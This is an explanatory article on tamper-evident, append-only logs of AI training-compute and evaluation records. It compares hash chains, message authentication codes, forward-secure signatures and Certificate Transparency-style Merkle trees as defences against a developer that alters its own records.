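# Tamper-evident, append-only logs of AI training and evaluation records: which hashes and signatures work

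## What the log must prove, and against whom

A tamper-evident log is a list of records that lets anyone who checks it detect changes to past entries. It does not stop whoever keeps the log from making those changes. Most such logs are also append-only, meaning that every later state of the log begins with every earlier state, unchanged. Researchers and governments have begun to consider these logs for artificial intelligence, where a developer may have to show outsiders how much computing power ("compute") went into training a model and how the model performed in tests for dangerous abilities. The party that writes and stores the log, usually the developer, is the log operator. Anyone who checks it is a verifier, whether a regulator, an auditor, a rival state or a member of the public.

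Outsiders would rely on the developer's own records because they can observe so little directly. Satellites and intelligence services can find a data centre and estimate its power supply, but they cannot find out what its chips are calculating. Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states have no reliable detailed knowledge of each other's computations. The researchers are more hopeful about cooperative verification, in which a Prover tries to demonstrate that it is keeping to an agreement and a Verifier examines the available information.

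The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists several verification methods, including human audits, whistleblower protection, hardware that attests to its own activity, and software audit trails that are hard to falsify. Hardware would require the least trust in the developer, but experts cited in the brief disagree about whether it can be built. Some estimate two years and tens of millions of dollars, while others think it is impossible. The Board therefore expects checks on compute to start with cryptographic audit trails, self-reporting, or both, and it warns that self-reporting is no substitute for outside oversight. An append-only log is still self-reporting, but the developer gives up the right to revise earlier entries.

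The most important entries are those on training compute and evaluations. A training compute entry might hold the run's identifier and dates, the number and type of chips, the total number of arithmetic operations, and a fingerprint of the finished model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). An evaluation entry might hold the same fingerprint, the test's name and version, the settings, the score, and the name of whoever ran the test. A verifier can use the shared fingerprint to tie the two entries to one model.

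Suppose a log has seven entries, and the third records that a training run used 1.2 × 10^26 operations. Suppose also that developers must report every run above 10^26 operations (California's SB 53 uses the same figure to define a frontier model). The developer never reported this run and now wants to change the third entry to 9 × 10^25, which is below the threshold, without anyone noticing.

### Hashes, signatures and commitments

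A hash function maps a message of any length to a short string of fixed length, called the hash or digest. This definition comes from *Hash Functions*, a page by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets the federal standards. SHA-256, a very widely used hash function, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. The calculation involves no secret, so anyone who hashes the same record gets the same result. Changing the operation count in the third entry flips about half of the 256 bits, in a pattern nobody can predict.

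A signer computes a digital signature with a secret key, and anyone else can check it with the matching public key. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) gives the example of a browser, which relies on a signature scheme to check that it has reached the authentic website. A signature on a log shows who vouched for it, but the same signer can still sign a different log later.

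A message authentication code does a similar job with one secret key that the writer and verifier share. The verifier checks a code by recomputing it with the key and comparing the results, so anyone who can check a code can also forge one. Someone without the key can't check or forge codes.

A commitment is a short value that fixes a record without revealing it. Usually the operator hashes the record together with a long random string, the salt, and publishes the result. Later it hands over the record and the salt (the opening), and the verifier hashes them and compares the result with the published value. Without the salt, a competitor could work out the record by guessing. Suppose it knows everything in the third entry except the operation count, which has two significant digits and lies between 10^24 and 10^28. That leaves 360 candidates, and a laptop can hash them all in about a millisecond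 to find the match.

A mathematics challenge from the Ramanujan Machine project uses published hashes in a similar way. Its website lists each submission by name, SHA-256 hash and time, beginning with one from 23:23:04 UTC on 1 July 2026, so an entrant cannot later swap in a better proof. The organisers keep that list, and the entrants are the ones with a motive to cheat. A developer that logs its own training runs has that motive and also keeps the log.

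### The requirement

The adversary is the company that operates the log, because it has a motive to alter its own records. Much of the work on secure logging instead assumes an intruder who breaks into an honest company's server and edits the records to hide the break-in. The operator writes every entry, stores the only full copy, holds the signing key, picks the salts, and decides what to send to which verifier. It also has more computing power than almost anyone else. It cannot break a sound hash function, forge another party's signature, or alter what verifiers have saved on their own machines. If no verifier has ever saved anything, the operator can build a new log with the figures it prefers, and no cryptography will help.

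A log of training and evaluation records meets the requirement if it passes four tests against this adversary.

1. Entries are binding. Once the operator has published the hash or commitment for an entry, it cannot produce a different entry that fits the same value. In the example, no opening of the third commitment reads 9 × 10^25.
2. The log only grows. A verifier who saved a short summary of the log at seven entries can check that the log at eight, or at eight thousand, still begins with the same seven in the same order. The operator may add an eighth entry that corrects the third. If it replaces, drops or reorders an old one, the check fails.
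3. All verifiers get one history. The operator cannot, undetected, keep one log with 1.2 × 10^26 for the regulator and another with 9 × 10^25 for everybody else, each of them growing properly on its own. Cryptographers call this trick a split view.
4. Checks need no secret key. A verifier can carry out every check with public information alone, a property that goes by the name of public verifiability.

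The fourth test determines who can verify the log at all. If checking it requires a secret key, a rival state can't do so, because no developer will give it the key. A regulator might hold a shared key, but if it announced that the log had failed its check, the developer could reply that the regulator had forged the evidence, and a third party could not tell who was right.

*Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) formally defines several of these properties as games that an adversary tries to win, with clinical trials and medical AI as the main application. Kao works for a vendor, Codebat Technologies, but readers can check the proofs themselves. In the binding game, the adversary wins by finding two different events that both pass verification against the same piece of evidence. The evidence has k fields, each a hash of some aspect of the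 event, and a signature over all of them. If two different events both pass, they must differ in some aspect that still hashes to the same value, so the adversary has found a collision (two inputs with the same hash). Kao shows that the adversary's chance of winning is at most k times the chance of finding a collision. The factor k comes from guessing which field collides, and comparing the fields one by one would remove it. The argument doesn't rely on the signing key being secret, so it also holds against a log operator who has the key.

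Kao's tamper-detection game does not cover a dishonest log operator. The adversary wins by producing valid evidence for an event that the honest signer never processed, and the proof assumes that the adversary lacks the signing key. A log operator has the key, so it can win by signing whatever it likes. Kao also proves a property called "non-equivocation", which means that nobody can find two different sequences of evidence with the same summary hash. This helps with the second test but doesn't settle the third, because an operator with a split view sends different summaries to two verifiers and doesn't need them to match.

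Kao's binding proof holds only if two different records never become the same string before hashing, a condition that a careless programmer could easily violate. Suppose the software joins the run number and the operation count with no separator. Run 1 with 12e25 operations and run 11 with 2e25 operations both become "112e25". Even with a hash function that works correctly, the developer could then open the same commitment as a run above the threshold or as a run well below it.

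A log that passes all four tests can still be false or incomplete, because hashes don't verify what the developer writes in it. The developer could enter 9 × 10^25 on the day the run ends, or log nothing about the run, and every check would succeed. But the developer has to settle on a figure early, perhaps before it knows where the threshold will lie or what an inspector will find, and a false figure then stays on file for comparison with other evidence. The UN Scientific Advisory Board mentions tamper-detecting power meters and monitors on the connections between chips as possible sources of such evidence.

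### Why second-preimage resistance is too weak

The first two tests depend on the hash function, which may have two different security properties. Second-preimage resistance means that, given a particular record, nobody can feasibly find a different record with the same hash. Collision resistance is stronger. It means that nobody can feasibly find any two different inputs with the same hash (Alamgir, Nejati and Bright, 2024, *SHA-256 Collision Attack with Programmatic SAT*), even though the attacker is free to choose both.

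The weaker guarantee would be enough against an intruder who arrives after the third entry is in the log. But the operator writes the entry, so it can prepare a true version with 1.2 × 10^26 and a false one with 9 × 10^25 before it publishes a hash. It can then generate an enormous number of variants of each by rewording a comment or adding a space, without changing what the record means to a human reader. It hashes these variants until a true one and a false one have the same hash. It publishes that hash, shows the true version to the inspector who visits that month, and keeps the false one for later. The salt protects the record from prying competitors, but it also makes this attack easier, because the operator chooses the salt and can create as many variants as it needs by changing it.

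Being free to choose both records also greatly reduces the computation needed to find a match. For a good hash of n bits, any given pair of inputs matches with probability 2^-n. Someone looking for a second preimage gets one new pair from each hash computed, so they expect to compute about 2^n hashes. Someone looking for a collision can compare each new hash with all the earlier ones. After k hashes there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of matches is about k²/2^(n+1), which reaches one when k is a little above 2^(n/2). This is called the birthday bound, after the puzzle in which 23 people are enough for an even chance that two share a birthday. The operator's variant with two piles takes about as much computation, because 2^(n/2) true versions and as many false ones make 2^n pairs across the piles, which gives one expected match.

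For SHA-256, the bound for a collision is about 2^128 hashes, or 3.4 × 10^38, compared with 2^256 for a second preimage. Even if each hash took a single operation (it takes well over a thousand), finding a collision would need as much arithmetic as nearly three trillion training runs of the size in the example. This margin shrinks quickly with shorter hashes. If a designer kept only the first 128 bits of every hash to save space, a second preimage would still take 2^128 hashes, but a collision would take only 2^64, about 1.8 × 10^19, which a company could afford to compute if it could afford the training run.

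### Which hash functions qualify

NIST approves the SHA-2 family, which includes SHA-256 and SHA-512, and the newer SHA-3 family. Members of either family with at least 256 bits of output are suitable for a log today. Chameleon hashes have a deliberate trapdoor, a secret that lets its holder find collisions at will. If a log uses one, the first thing to check is whether the operator holds the secret.

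SHA-1 no longer qualifies. It dates from 1995 and produces a 160-bit hash, so even without flaws, finding a collision would take only about 2^80 hash computations. According to NIST, cryptographers announced a serious attack on its collision resistance in 2005, and the agency urged a rapid move to SHA-2 the following year. In 2017 a team from CWI Amsterdam and Google published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. In 2020 Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin produced a collision between two messages whose beginnings an attacker can choose separately. A developer could use this kind of attack to prepare two versions of one log entry with the same hash. SHA-1's retirement has been slow. After the end of 2030, NIST will move validated cryptographic modules that still offer it as an approved algorithm to a historical list (NIST, 2022).

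Press accounts tend to blur which attacks on SHA-1 are practical. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST to Scrap SHA-1 Algorithm by 2030* describes fraudulent messages with the same hash as "the original", as though attackers could match the hash of any existing document. Nobody has publicly shown a practical way to do that. A log built on SHA-1 might well withstand an intruder who tries to replace an existing record, but its own operator could prepare two records with the same hash in advance and later swap one for the other.

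SHA-256 processes each block of input in 64 steps, and cryptanalysts gauge its safety by attacking versions with fewer steps. Progress was slow for years. *Practical Collision on SHA-512* (Li, 2025) lists practical collisions for 27 steps in 2011, 28 in 2013 and 31 in 2024. Theoretical attacks stood at 31 steps from 2013 until *Collision Attacks on SHA-256 up to 37 Steps with Improved Trail Search* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reached 37. *Pushing the Limit of Memory-efficient Collision Attack Framework for SHA-2* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) then brought practical collisions to 35 steps. By June, *Pushing Collision Attacks on SHA-2 to 39 Steps* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had raised the SHA-256 record to 38.

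Collision attacks gained seven steps in a few months, after gaining none for more than a decade. But the work required rises steeply with the number of steps. The June paper puts the work of finding a collision at 2^58.1 for 36 steps and 2^104.3 for 38, and its method gives no effective attack on 39-step SHA-256. An attack that takes more than 2^128 work is no better than the birthday search, and full SHA-256 has 64 steps, 26 more than the paper's attack reaches.

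AI makes the outlook harder to judge. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview had reduced the work needed to break the smallest version of HAWK, a candidate signature scheme, from 2^64 to 2^38. In the same post, Anthropic mentions a gain of less than tenfold against SHA-1 and no gain against SHA-256 or SHA-3. But the company operating an AI log may also be the one whose models find such attacks, and it doesn't have to publish them. Hashing every entry with both SHA-256 and SHA3-256 is a precaution that takes little extra computation. The two hashes have quite different internal designs, and the operator would need a single pair of records that collides under both.

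Once verifiers hold an entry's hash, an operator that did not prepare two colliding versions beforehand can replace the entry only by finding a second preimage. A collision attack discovered later does not provide one. A log can therefore change its hash function midway, provided it does so before the operator can find collisions, which may be before any attack is published.

Signatures may be at more immediate risk. In early December 2026, US intelligence officials and some of the largest technology companies urged everyone to upgrade their cryptography after a series of AI-assisted discoveries, some of them still secret, according to Bloomberg's *Crypto crisis deepens as Bitcoin fails to offer refuge*. The officials saw no immediate, widespread threat. Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, went further and advised people to assume that anything relying on RSA or elliptic curves,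 the basis of most signatures now in use, can be broken, according to Denar.mk's *Маск го загрижи светот*. If signatures could be forged, the third entry would still be fixed, because the hash alone binds it. But the developer could disown a log it had signed by blaming a forger, and it could forge the signature of any outside party whose approval was supposed to rule out a split view.

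## Hash chains kept by one party, with and without a secret key

Cryptographers designed early tamper-evident audit logs to withstand an intruder who takes over the logging computer. An ordinary message authentication code gives little protection, because the intruder finds the secret key on the same machine and can recompute every code. In a 1997 technical report, Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee suggested changing the key at regular intervals and deleting the old one. An intruder who steals the current key can't forge codes for entries made under earlier keys, a property known as forward integrity. *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (Bellare and Yee, 2001) extended the idea to secret-key cryptography in general.

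### A new key for every entry

*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes a scheme that changes the key after every entry and adds a hash chain. One machine, which an intruder might take over, writes the log and only occasionally communicates with a trusted machine elsewhere. The steps below leave out the encryption of the entries.

1. Before the first entry, the logging machine picks a random key A_1 and sends a copy to the trusted machine.
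2. To write entry j, it computes a chain hash Y_j = H(Y_(j−1) || entry_j), where || means joining two strings. Each chain hash therefore depends on every entry so far.
3. It computes a message authentication code on Y_j with the key A_j, and stores the code with the entry.
4. It computes the next key, A_(j+1) = H(A_j), and erases A_j.

Suppose an intruder takes over the machine just after the seventh entry. The only key there is A_8, which lets the intruder write the eighth entry and everything after it. Changing the third entry would change the chain hashes Y_3 through Y_7, so the intruder would need keys A_3 through A_7 to compute new codes for those five entries. The intruder can't feasibly recover these keys from A_8, because that would mean running the hash function backwards. The trusted machine still has A_1, so it can compute every later key by hashing forwards and check every code.

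Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that after a break-in, the machine will log whatever the intruder wants. They add that cryptography can't stop anyone from deleting entries, and that the trusted machine will detect a deletion only when it next checks the log.

To check the log while it is still on the captured machine, an auditor recomputes the chain hashes and asks the trusted machine to check only the last code, which Schneier and Kelsey regard as in effect a code on all the earlier entries. Ma and Tsudik showed in *A New Approach to Secure Logging* that this check fails after a break-in. The intruder changes the third entry, recomputes Y_3 to Y_7, leaves the old codes in place, and writes an eighth entry with a valid code under A_8. The auditor then approves the false log because the chain hashes are consistent and the last code is correct. The trusted machine finds the forgery only when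 it later receives the whole log and checks the codes one by one.

Evolving keys are still in use. Ghaf's *Forward Secure Sealing* describes a system that seals audit logs at set intervals with an evolving key, which is a sound design for defending against attackers who gain full control of a machine.

### Whoever can check the codes can forge them

The operator of an AI log is present when the machine picks A_1, so it can keep a copy of that key, compute A_3 to A_7 whenever it likes, and write new codes for a third entry that reads 9 × 10^25 operations. The log looks the same whether or not the operator erased its old keys. Schneier and Kelsey mention the case of a person who controls the logging computer and wants to "rewrite history". But their scheme can only help there if something keeps that person from reading the first key, such as the tamper-resistant smart cards they have in mind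 for electronic wallets. A developer that runs the log on its own servers can read that key.

Whoever runs the trusted machine also has A_1 and can forge any entry. Ma and Tsudik tried to limit the damage with two sets of codes, one under a key for auditors and the other under a key for the trusted machine. A dishonest auditor can then forge entries that pass other auditors' checks but not the trusted machine's, though everyone still has to trust whoever runs that machine.

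A 2026 format for the logs of AI agents has the same weakness in a plainer form. Shotwell, in *We Published a Formal Spec for Tamper-Evident AI Audit Chains*, describes the chain used by AIR Blackbox, an open-source tool that records an agent's calls to models and other software. It relies on HMAC-SHA256, a standard way of making a message authentication code out of SHA-256. The code for record i is

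c_i = HMAC(key, c_(i−1) || record_i),

with the word "genesis" standing in for the previous code at the first record. The key never changes, so an intruder who steals it can rewrite the entire log, including the part from before the break-in. Shotwell's verification program needs the same key. In Shotwell's own words, "only key holders can produce or verify the chain".

The format therefore does not meet the requirement that logs can be checked without a secret key. Shotwell presents it as a way to meet Article 12 of the EU AI Act, but the quoted sentence requires only that high-risk systems be able to log events automatically.

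The verification program printed in the post also has a flaw that an attacker can exploit without the key. It checks a record's code only if the record has one. If someone edits record 5 and deletes the codes from record 5 onwards, the program skips those checks and reports that the chain is intact.

### Forward-secure signatures

Digital signatures remove the need for a shared key, but an ordinary signature doesn't protect old entries after a break-in, because an intruder who steals the secret key can sign replacements. *A forward-secure digital signature scheme* (Bellare and Miner, 1999) describes a method in which the public key stays the same for the life of the log, while the signer updates the secret key at regular intervals and erases the old one. An intruder who gets the current secret key can't sign anything dated to an earlier period.

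One simple way to build such a scheme is to generate a separate key pair for each period in advance and sign all the public keys with a master key. The signer destroys the master secret key immediately and each period's secret key when that period ends. Verifiers need only the master public key. Bellare and Miner's scheme is more compact, but its security depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, as RSA's does. In *Simple Forward-Secure Signatures From Any Signature Scheme*, Krawczyk (2001) showed how to build a forward-secure scheme from any ordinary signature scheme, so a log can use one whose security does not depend on factoring.

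Ma and Tsudik applied forward-secure signatures to logs, combining each new entry's signature with the previous ones into a single signature. They timed three versions on a laptop with a 1.73 GHz processor. The fastest took about 5.6 milliseconds to sign an entry and 21 seconds to verify 10,000 entries, and the slowest took 30 milliseconds and five and a half minutes. These speeds might be too slow for a busy server, but a developer's training runs would rarely produce 10,000 entries.

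Checking these logs requires no secret key. But the operator can still rewrite entries, because it generated the first secret key and can keep it. Ma and Tsudik define the attacker as someone who doesn't know the log's initial secrets, which excludes the operator.

Signatures help in a dispute. If a regulator kept a signed copy of the log with 1.2 × 10^26 in the third entry, and the developer later presents a signed copy with 9 × 10^25, anyone can verify that the developer signed both. With a shared key, either party could have made either copy. With forward security, the developer also can't disown last year's signature because someone stole this year's key, although it could still claim that the theft happened earlier.

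### Cutting off the newest entries

A chain hash covers the entries before it and none of those after. If someone removes the last entry from a log of seven, the other six still form an unbroken chain, and every code or signature on them is still valid. Ma and Tsudik call this a truncation attack. An intruder has good reason to try it, since the newest entries are likely to show the break-in. The attack worked on Schneier and Kelsey's logs, Bellare and Yee's logs, and an earlier signature-based design by Jason Holt.

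Schneier and Kelsey's logs end with a closing record, after which the logging machine erases its last key, so an intruder who arrives later can't cut the log short and write a new closing record at an earlier position. The logging machine also registers each log with the trusted machine at the start, so nobody can delete the whole file and claim it never existed. But the closing record gives no protection while the log is open, and a developer's log of training runs would stay open for years. The developer could close the log every month and start another, but up to a month of entries would still be exposed to truncation.

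Ma and Tsudik's remedy also works on an open log. In the version with message authentication codes, the machine keeps one tag for the entire log and updates it with each entry:

tag_i = H(tag_(i−1) || MAC(A_i, entry_i)).

It then erases the old tag, the individual code and the key. An intruder who removes the seventh entry needs tag_6 to match the remaining six, but can't recover it from tag_7 or recompute it without the erased keys. Axoflow's *The secure-logging manual page* describes a similar defence in current logging software, with a code over the complete archive in a separate file. Both defences depend on the old tags being gone. An intruder who finds tag_6 in a backup can put it back, and a log operator can save every tag as it is created.

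Numbering the entries doesn't solve the problem either. After a reader's comment, Shotwell said that a later version of the AIR Blackbox format would probably number the records in each session, so that a jump from 14 to 16 would show that one was missing. But removing the last record leaves no jump, and someone who holds the key can also remove a record from the middle, renumber the rest and compute new codes.

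### Chains that anyone can check

Several newer formats for AI logs do without a key. The basic construction is

h_i = H(h_(i−1) || record_i),

where h_0 is a fixed value such as a row of zeros. The last hash in the chain, often called its head, depends on every record and on their order. To verify the log, anyone can start at the first record, recompute each hash and compare it with the stored one.

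*halo-record*, an open-source Python package that logs what an AI agent does, includes in each record the hash of the previous one. It converts each record to a standard form of JSON, a common text format for data, and hashes it with SHA-256. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a similar chain with optional signatures.

*PALA-1* (Sparysh and Verteletskyi, 2026) describes a log format for AI systems and robots that may have no network connection and little computing power. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document with no official standing. Each record has a short header and a body. The header contains a sequence number, the hash of the previous header and the hash of the body. The chain runs through the headers alone, so an auditor who isn't allowed to read the bodies can still check that the records link correctly. Avoiding signatures also saves computation. In the project's own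 measurements, signing every record took 45 to 61 times as long as hashing its header, and checking the signatures took 116 to 168 times as long.

The two formats differ in how they turn a record into bytes. The JSON standard that *halo-record* uses treats numbers as 64-bit floating-point values, which can't represent every large integer exactly. Sparysh and Verteletskyi avoid JSON because a time in nanoseconds is already too large. Operation counts are far larger, and near 1.2 × 10^26, neighbouring floating-point values are about 17 billion apart. Two slightly different counts can therefore become the same text and produce the same hash. An error of that size wouldn't move a run across the reporting threshold, but it breaks the rule that different records must never become the same string. Storing the count as text avoids the problem.

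Software that checks such a chain is good at finding crude changes. In *AuditWeave*, Nakrani (2026) edited, reordered, deleted or inserted an event in a freshly built log, 500 times each, and left the rest of the chain as it was. Verification detected all 2,000 changes. Nakrani acknowledges that someone who controls the storage could recompute the entire chain after making a change, and that the library alone doesn't defend against this.

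### Rewriting the third entry

The developer in the running example can do this without special skill. It changes the operation count in the third record from 1.2 × 10^26 to 9 × 10^25. A verifier would notice this change alone, because the record no longer matches h_3. So the developer computes a new hash, h_3′, puts it into the fourth record, computes h_4′, and continues to h_7′. The first two hashes stay the same. After five hash computations, the log passes every check, and a verifier who sees it for the first time cannot tell it from an unaltered one. At the speed Nakrani measured for recording events, rebuilding a chain of 100,000 events would take about four seconds.

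The only trace is that the head has changed from h_7 to h_7′, so detecting the change requires somebody outside the company to have kept h_7. They need to save only the number of entries and the head at that point, here seven and the 32 bytes of h_7. When the verifier next receives the log, perhaps with 8,000 entries, it recomputes the chain over the first seven and compares the result with the saved head. A mismatch means those entries were changed. The comparison also detects truncation, because a log with only six entries has no seventh hash to compare.

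The developer can't avoid this without finding a collision, because any two versions of the seven entries with different third records but the same h_7 contain one. The last hashes are equal, so their inputs either collide or are identical, and identical inputs contain the same h_6. The same argument applies to h_6, then h_5 and h_4. If none of these steps gives a collision, the two values of h_3 are equal, and their inputs collide because one contains 1.2 × 10^26 and the other 9 × 10^25. The chain therefore needs a collision-resistant hash function, just as a single entry does.

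Any saved hash from h_3 onwards would expose the edit, but h_2 would not, because it doesn't cover the third entry. If the developer releases the head once a month, it can rewrite entries added since the last release without anyone noticing. Sparysh and Verteletskyi therefore have verifiers report three results separately: whether the records fit together, whether the log is complete when compared with a head from outside it, and whether an external party saw that head at a given time. When the last record is removed from their published test log of twelve records, the log still passes the first check but fails the second.

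The outside copy has to be stored where the operator cannot change it. PALA-1 allows a device to keep the head in its own operating system's password store, which protects against accidents and some intruders. Sparysh and Verteletskyi state that this does not protect against the device's owner, who controls both the log and the store. Having a security chip sign the log does not help either, because the chip will sign any chain the owner gives it.

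The documentation for *halo-record* overstates what a chain held by the operator proves. It states that such a chain proves that nobody edited or reordered the records, and fails to prove only that none are missing. But an operator that can recompute the chain after deleting records can also recompute it after changing one number. A reader raised this problem when the package's author, posting as brian_kuan, announced it on Hacker News in *Show HN*, asking why the holder couldn't edit a record and then "re-seal" the chain. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* nevertheless repeated the documentation's claim in August 2026. The project offers a remedy, in which an outside witness periodically receives the record count and the head of the chain. That would expose edits as well as deletions, as long as the customer has reason to trust the witness.

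Schneier and Kelsey proposed a version of this idea in 1998, in which several logging machines record each other's current chain hashes in their own logs. To rewrite an old entry unnoticed, an attacker would then have to alter the logs of machines it didn't control.

A saved head is stronger evidence if the operator has signed it together with the count. Otherwise the developer can say that the regulator made up h_7. Even signed heads don't rule out a split view, which only independent witnesses or a comparison between verifiers would reveal.

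A simple chain is also inconvenient to check in part. To show an inspector that the third entry belongs under h_7, the developer must supply h_2 and every record from the third to the seventh. If the log has 8,000 entries, proving the third means supplying nearly all the records. Chaining salted commitments instead of the records keeps the other entries private, but the inspector still needs one commitment for each later entry. A Merkle tree, which arranges the hashes in a branching structure, reduces this to about thirteen hashes for a log of that size.

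## Certificate Transparency: a Merkle tree that anyone can check

In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued more than 500 fraudulent certificates. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular website, and browsers accepted certificates from any authority on their lists. One of the fraudulent certificates was for google.com, and somebody used it to intercept the traffic of Google users in Iran. Google learned of it only about seven weeks after the intruder created it, because website owners had no way to look up certificates issued in their names.

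Engineers at Google responded with Certificate Transparency (CT), a system of public, append-only logs of certificates. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie et al., 2013) was the first published specification, RFC 6962. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) revised it as RFC 9162 and kept the same tree of hashes. A website's owner can find a false certificate by watching the logs, though the logs don't stop an authority from issuing one. Laurie and colleagues point out that the same mechanism could log any binary data, which would include records of training runs.

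On the web, certificate authorities submit certificates to logs, which other organisations often run, and anyone can check the logs. The submitter gets a signed receipt in which the log operator promises to add the certificate within a fixed time, usually 24 hours. If the certificate never appears, the receipt is evidence that the operator broke its promise. An AI developer that logs its own runs would be both submitter and operator, so nobody outside the company would hold a receipt for an entry the company left out.

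### Building the tree

CT arranges its hashes in a Merkle tree, named after Ralph Merkle, who introduced the structure in a 1979 doctoral thesis. Each entry d has a leaf hash, and each node above the leaves is a hash of the two hashes below it:

leaf = H(0x00 || d)

node = H(0x01 || left || right)

Here 0x00 and 0x01 are single bytes with the values 0 and 1. The hash at the top is the root. To build a tree over n entries, the operator puts the first k entries on the left, where k is the largest power of two smaller than n, and the rest on the right, then divides each side by the same rule. Seven entries split into four and three, and the three split into two and one. In the diagram, L_3 is the leaf hash of the third entry, N_34 is the node over the third and fourth, and R_7 is the root for seven entries.

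```
                  R_7
               /       \
         N_1234         N_567
         /    \         /   \
      N_12    N_34    N_56   L_7
      /  \    /  \    /  \
    L_1 L_2 L_3 L_4 L_5 L_6
```

When the developer adds an eighth entry, a node over four entries replaces N_567 and the root changes. N_1234 never changes, because its half of the tree is full.

The two prefixes ensure that the input for a leaf hash can never be the same string as the input for a node hash. Laurie and colleagues describe this separation as necessary for second-preimage resistance. Suppose there were no prefixes, and an entry consisted of two 32-byte values, a salted commitment followed by a fingerprint of the model's weights. Hashing that entry would be the same calculation as hashing a node with two leaves under it. The developer could pick two values that were really the leaf hashes of two hidden records,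 one with a high operation count and one with a low count. Later it could produce whichever record it preferred, with a proof that the record had been in the log all along. A verifier might notice that the proof was one hash too long for the size of the tree, but a programmer could easily leave that check out.

### Signed tree heads

At regular intervals the operator signs a tree head, which contains the number of entries, the root hash and the time. A verifier can save this short record instead of the whole log. If no new entries arrive within the maximum delay, the operator must sign the same root again with a new time. When no new runs were logged, a developer following this rule would sign a statement to that effect every day.

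The specification also limits how often an operator may sign a tree head. Otherwise the operator could create a unique tree head for each visitor and use it to recognise that visitor later.

### Proving that an entry is in the log

Suppose an inspector has the signed tree head for seven entries and wants to check the third, which records 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The developer supplies that entry and an inclusion proof of three hashes, L_4, N_12 and N_567. The inspector then computes hashes up the tree.

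1. Hash the entry to get L_3 = H(0x00 || entry_3).
2. Compute N_34 = H(0x01 || L_3 || L_4).
3. Compute N_1234 = H(0x01 || N_12 || N_34).
4. Compute H(0x01 || N_1234 || N_567) and compare the result with the root in the tree head.

If the developer supplies a version with 9 × 10^25 operations, the first step gives a different hash, which changes each later hash up to the top, and the last comparison fails. The inspector doesn't need to see the other six entries. A developer would put salted commitments in the leaves so that the inspector couldn't guess the fourth record from L_4. CT doesn't need salted commitments because certificates are public.

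### Proving that the log has only grown

An inclusion proof covers only one tree head, and the developer could later sign another over a different history. A consistency proof lets a verifier check that the newer log still begins with the older log's entries. Suppose a verifier saved the tree head with root R_3 when the log had three entries, and the log now has seven. In this case, which Laurie and colleagues also work through, the proof consists of four hashes, L_3, L_4, N_12 and N_567, from which the verifier rebuilds both roots.

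1. Compute H(0x01 || N_12 || L_3) and compare it with the saved root R_3.
2. Compute N_34 = H(0x01 || L_3 || L_4).
3. Compute N_1234 = H(0x01 || N_12 || N_34).
4. Compute H(0x01 || N_1234 || N_567) and compare it with the root in the new tree head.

Now suppose the developer has changed the third entry to 9 × 10^25, recomputed the leaf hash, now L_3′, and the nodes above it, and signed a new tree head with the root R_7′. If the proof it sends the verifier contains the original L_3, the first comparison succeeds, but the last step gives R_7 instead of R_7′. If the proof contains L_3′, the last comparison succeeds and the first one fails. The verifier uses the same value in both calculations, so the developer cannot make both comparisons succeed.

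If a verifier also kept an inclusion proof for the original third entry and obtains one for the new version, they can show anyone who has the developer's public key that the developer signed two different third entries. A tree head saved at seven entries protects all seven. The proof that the log has grown from seven to eight entries also takes four hashes.

The verifier has to take both sizes from signed tree heads, because the proof alone doesn't determine them. A code comment in a Merkle tree library on docs.rs warns about this. The four hashes above would also pass as a proof that the log had grown from three entries to five, six or eight, because the verifier gets only the hash N_567, which doesn't show how many entries lie under it.

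Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that an operator can still get around these checks by showing different clients different versions of the log.

### What the proofs cost

An inclusion proof contains at most one hash for each level of the tree below the root. For a million entries, that is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256, and doubling the log adds one more hash. A consistency proof for a million-entry log contains at most 21 hashes.

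This way of proving consistency came from *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009). Unlike Schneier and Kelsey, Crosby and Wallach assume from the start that an untrusted party writes, stores and signs the whole log, which is an AI developer's position. Their history tree is almost the same as CT's tree, but it treats unfilled places differently, and its proofs contain only "frozen" hashes, those over full branches that will never change. A proof from three entries to seven therefore takes five hashes, with N_56 and L_7 replacing N_567.

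To test the design, Crosby and Wallach collected four million events from thirteen of their department's servers and replayed them twenty times, making a log of 80 million events. The proof for a randomly chosen event averaged 3,100 bytes. With a hash chain, the same proof would have needed 40 million hashes on average, or about 800 megabytes. The proofs were larger than the hashes alone would require, partly because each node also included 20 bytes of search data.

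Speed depended mainly on signing and on the disk. One processor core could add 1,750 events a second, with signing taking 83% of its time. Without signing, it could add 10,500. The machine produced 8,600 inclusion proofs a second for recent events, which were in memory, but only 32 a second for events scattered across the whole log. The tree took up 13.6 gigabytes, nearly as much as the events themselves, which took up 14.0. A log of training runs would be far smaller, so neither speed nor storage should be a problem for a developer. The prototype used SHA-1 and 1,024-bit DSA signatures, and a new log should use neither.

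Crosby and Wallach also describe a feature that CT lacks and would suit a compute log. Each node can carry a summary of the entries below it, such as the largest value, and the hashes cover these summaries. In their example, a bank uses this to list every transaction above a given amount and prove that the list is complete. A regulator could similarly ask a developer for every run above 10^26 operations. The developer would reveal the third entry and the summaries for three closed branches (the first two entries, the fourth, and the last three), each with a maximum below 10^26. The regulator would then know that no other entry had a figure above 10^26 attached. However, the maxima would reveal something about the other runs, and the developer could attach a false figure to an entry, which would be discovered only when somebody opened that entry.

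### Why a false proof needs a collision

Crosby and Wallach define the goal as a rule that two entries must be identical if valid inclusion proofs show them at the same position under two tree heads and a valid consistency proof links those heads. A developer can break this rule only by finding a hash collision.

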